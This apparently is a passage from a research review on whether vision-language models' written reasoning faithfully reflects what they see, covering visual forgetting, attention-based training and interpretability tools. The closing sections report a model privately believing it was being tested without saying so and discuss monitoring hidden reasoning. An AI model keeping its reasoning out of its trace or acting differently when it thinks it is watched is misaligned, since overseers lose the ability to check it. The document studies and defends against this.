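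Lv and colleagues asked 12 models whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Answering yes to both is a contradiction. GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones, which Lv and colleagues take as a sign that uncertain models guess. But the rate fell in seven of the nine open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it dropped from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that completely misses a difference can consistently answer that the pictures are the same, so some of these models may have contradicted themselves less on hard pairs because they missed more of the differences.

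On pairs with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V detected a change 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for matching the visual evidence. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying". However, a model can pass the detection test by detecting just one difference, while a full description requires all of them. GLM-4.5V identified only 57% of the changed object categories, so its reasoning may have scored low simply because it missed the rest.

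Lv and colleagues also examined the models' attention to the pictures. In some failures, the model barely attended to the changed region, which they call perceptual blindness. In others, it attended to the right region but described it wrongly, which they call perception-reasoning dissociation. Attention alone can't establish this second diagnosis, because a model might attend to a red cup and still fail to register that it is red.

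They propose two internal origins:

- **Fading attention.** In Qwen2.5-VL, the system prompt draws much of the attention in early layers, and attention to the image then declines as the model writes.
- **Overriding in feed-forward layers.** Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token separately. In unfaithful cases, the feed-forward step changed the internal values much more than in faithful ones, while the attention step looked similar in both. Lv and colleagues suggest that stored associations override weak visual evidence at this point.

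The feed-forward finding is only a correlation, and a difficult picture could produce both the larger change and the wrong answer. The proposed remedy provides a partial causal test. It strengthens attention to the image, weakens some feed-forward updates and favours words whose probability drops when part of the picture is masked. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised consistency between the paired answers from 38.2% to 43.8% and the reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%. Because the remedy makes all three changes together, the improvement does not show which proposed cause matters. The benchmark also compares finished models, not the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that training caused either failure.

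### Does a long trace crowd out the picture?

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three visual reasoning models at different points in their reasoning traces and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first as the models reasoned longer, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

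Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55% of them to misperception and 33% to faulty logic. In most of the misperception cases, Vision-R1 would have answered correctly if it had stopped at some earlier point.

This last result probably overstates how often longer reasoning misled the model. The more stopping points researchers try, the more likely one is to produce a right answer by chance. A model that guessed independently among four options at each of five points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is loose.

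The proposed cause is visual forgetting, in which the model uses the image less as its reasoning trace grows. In a mathematics example, Vision-R1's attention to the image fell to almost nothing as the trace grew. Some decline is unavoidable because the image shares attention with more and more text. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens and attention is spread evenly, the image gets 83% of it after 200 text tokens and 25% after 3,000. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image. The model may also have copied what it needed from the image into its text early on.

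An intervention gives better evidence. Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the trace, which sharply increased attention to it and raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points. Inserting sentences such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less. They conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause limiting visual reasoning, but a gain of 1.5 points supports only the claim that it contributes. Shi and colleagues found that doubling attention to a swapped picture helped much more, which is stronger evidence that attention can matter.

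Li and colleagues found that reasoning tokens attended to the image more after reinforcement learning, mainly in the middle and late layers. This is compatible with visual forgetting, because a model's attention to the image can increase with training and still be lower at the end of a trace than at the beginning.

### Training attention directly

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a method that makes attention a training target. The developers had Gemini 3 Flash draw boxes around the parts of each image that matter to the question, then trained the model in two stages.

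The first is supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples. Before reasoning, the model processes a special "focus" token. If s is the share of this token's attention that falls inside the boxes, training minimises

−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

along with the usual loss for the text. The expression is smallest when s = 0.8, so the model learns to direct about four fifths of the token's attention to the relevant regions.

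The second stage uses GRPO on 13,200 examples:

1. The model writes a response to the original image.
2. The developers mask the boxed regions and calculate how much the model's prediction for each token of that response changes. Large changes identify the tokens that depend on the picture.
3. They divide the average attention to the image from those tokens by the average from the remaining tokens.
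4. If the ratio exceeds 2 and the answer is right, the response earns an attention reward, in addition to the reward for the right answer.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples, then GRPO | 48.6% |
| Focus token added to fine-tuning | 49.2% |
| Attention reward added to GRPO | 51.3% |

The attention reward produced the largest single improvement after ordinary GRPO. But in the 3B model, a high weight on either the focus loss or the attention reward made answers less robust to changes in the picture than no weight.

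The masking step is causal, like the comparison of real and irrelevant crops in Visual Evidence Gain, because it tests how changing the image affects the prediction. The reward is less direct because it depends on a ratio of attention. Suppose picture-dependent tokens put 10% of their attention on the image and other tokens put 6%. The ratio is 1.7, which earns no reward. If the other tokens drop to 4%, the ratio rises to 2.5 and earns the reward, even though the picture-dependent tokens still put only 10% of their attention on the image.

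To test whether the model uses visual information, the developers had Gemini 3 Flash list the key facts in 788 geometry problems. Gemini then judged whether each response stated those facts and used them correctly.

| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | All facts stated and used | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
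| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

The fourth column, the product of the two before it, gives the share of all facts that a model both stated and used. The developers conclude that using facts faithfully matters more for accuracy than stating them. Vision-SR1 does show that a model can state facts without using them, since it stated the most facts and used the smallest share of them. But Faithful-MR1's figure in the fourth column is about the same as that of the untrained model, which got far fewer answers right. Most of the gain in accuracy must therefore come from something else, such as better calculation. The method may mainly have taught the model to leave out facts it wasn't going to use.

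### Turning internal activity into text

Attention shows where information could come from, but not what the model represents. One way to find out is to train a probe, a small program that predicts something, such as the position of a Sokoban box, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the agent may not use it to choose a move.

Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from those words. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

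Nothing in this training explicitly rewards descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, like the imagined agent that opened with "Now" or "Next" depending on the side of the box. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not write this down.

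Another approach lists the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now puts more emphasis on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly because, as models become more capable, more of their thinking may happen without appearing in the trace. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy this kind of monitoring.

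Success in such an audit doesn't establish that these tools would work for a vision-language agent, because what Claude believes about its situation differs from what an agent sees on a game board. Sokoban would be a good test, because the simulator records where everything is. Researchers could translate the agent's internal activity just before it writes, then compare the translation with the true board, the written trace and the move. Suppose the box is on the right, the translation places it there, the trace places it on the left, and the agent moves right. That would suggest that the trace misreports what guided the move. To confirm this, researchers would change the internal activity to represent a box on the left and see whether the agent moves left.
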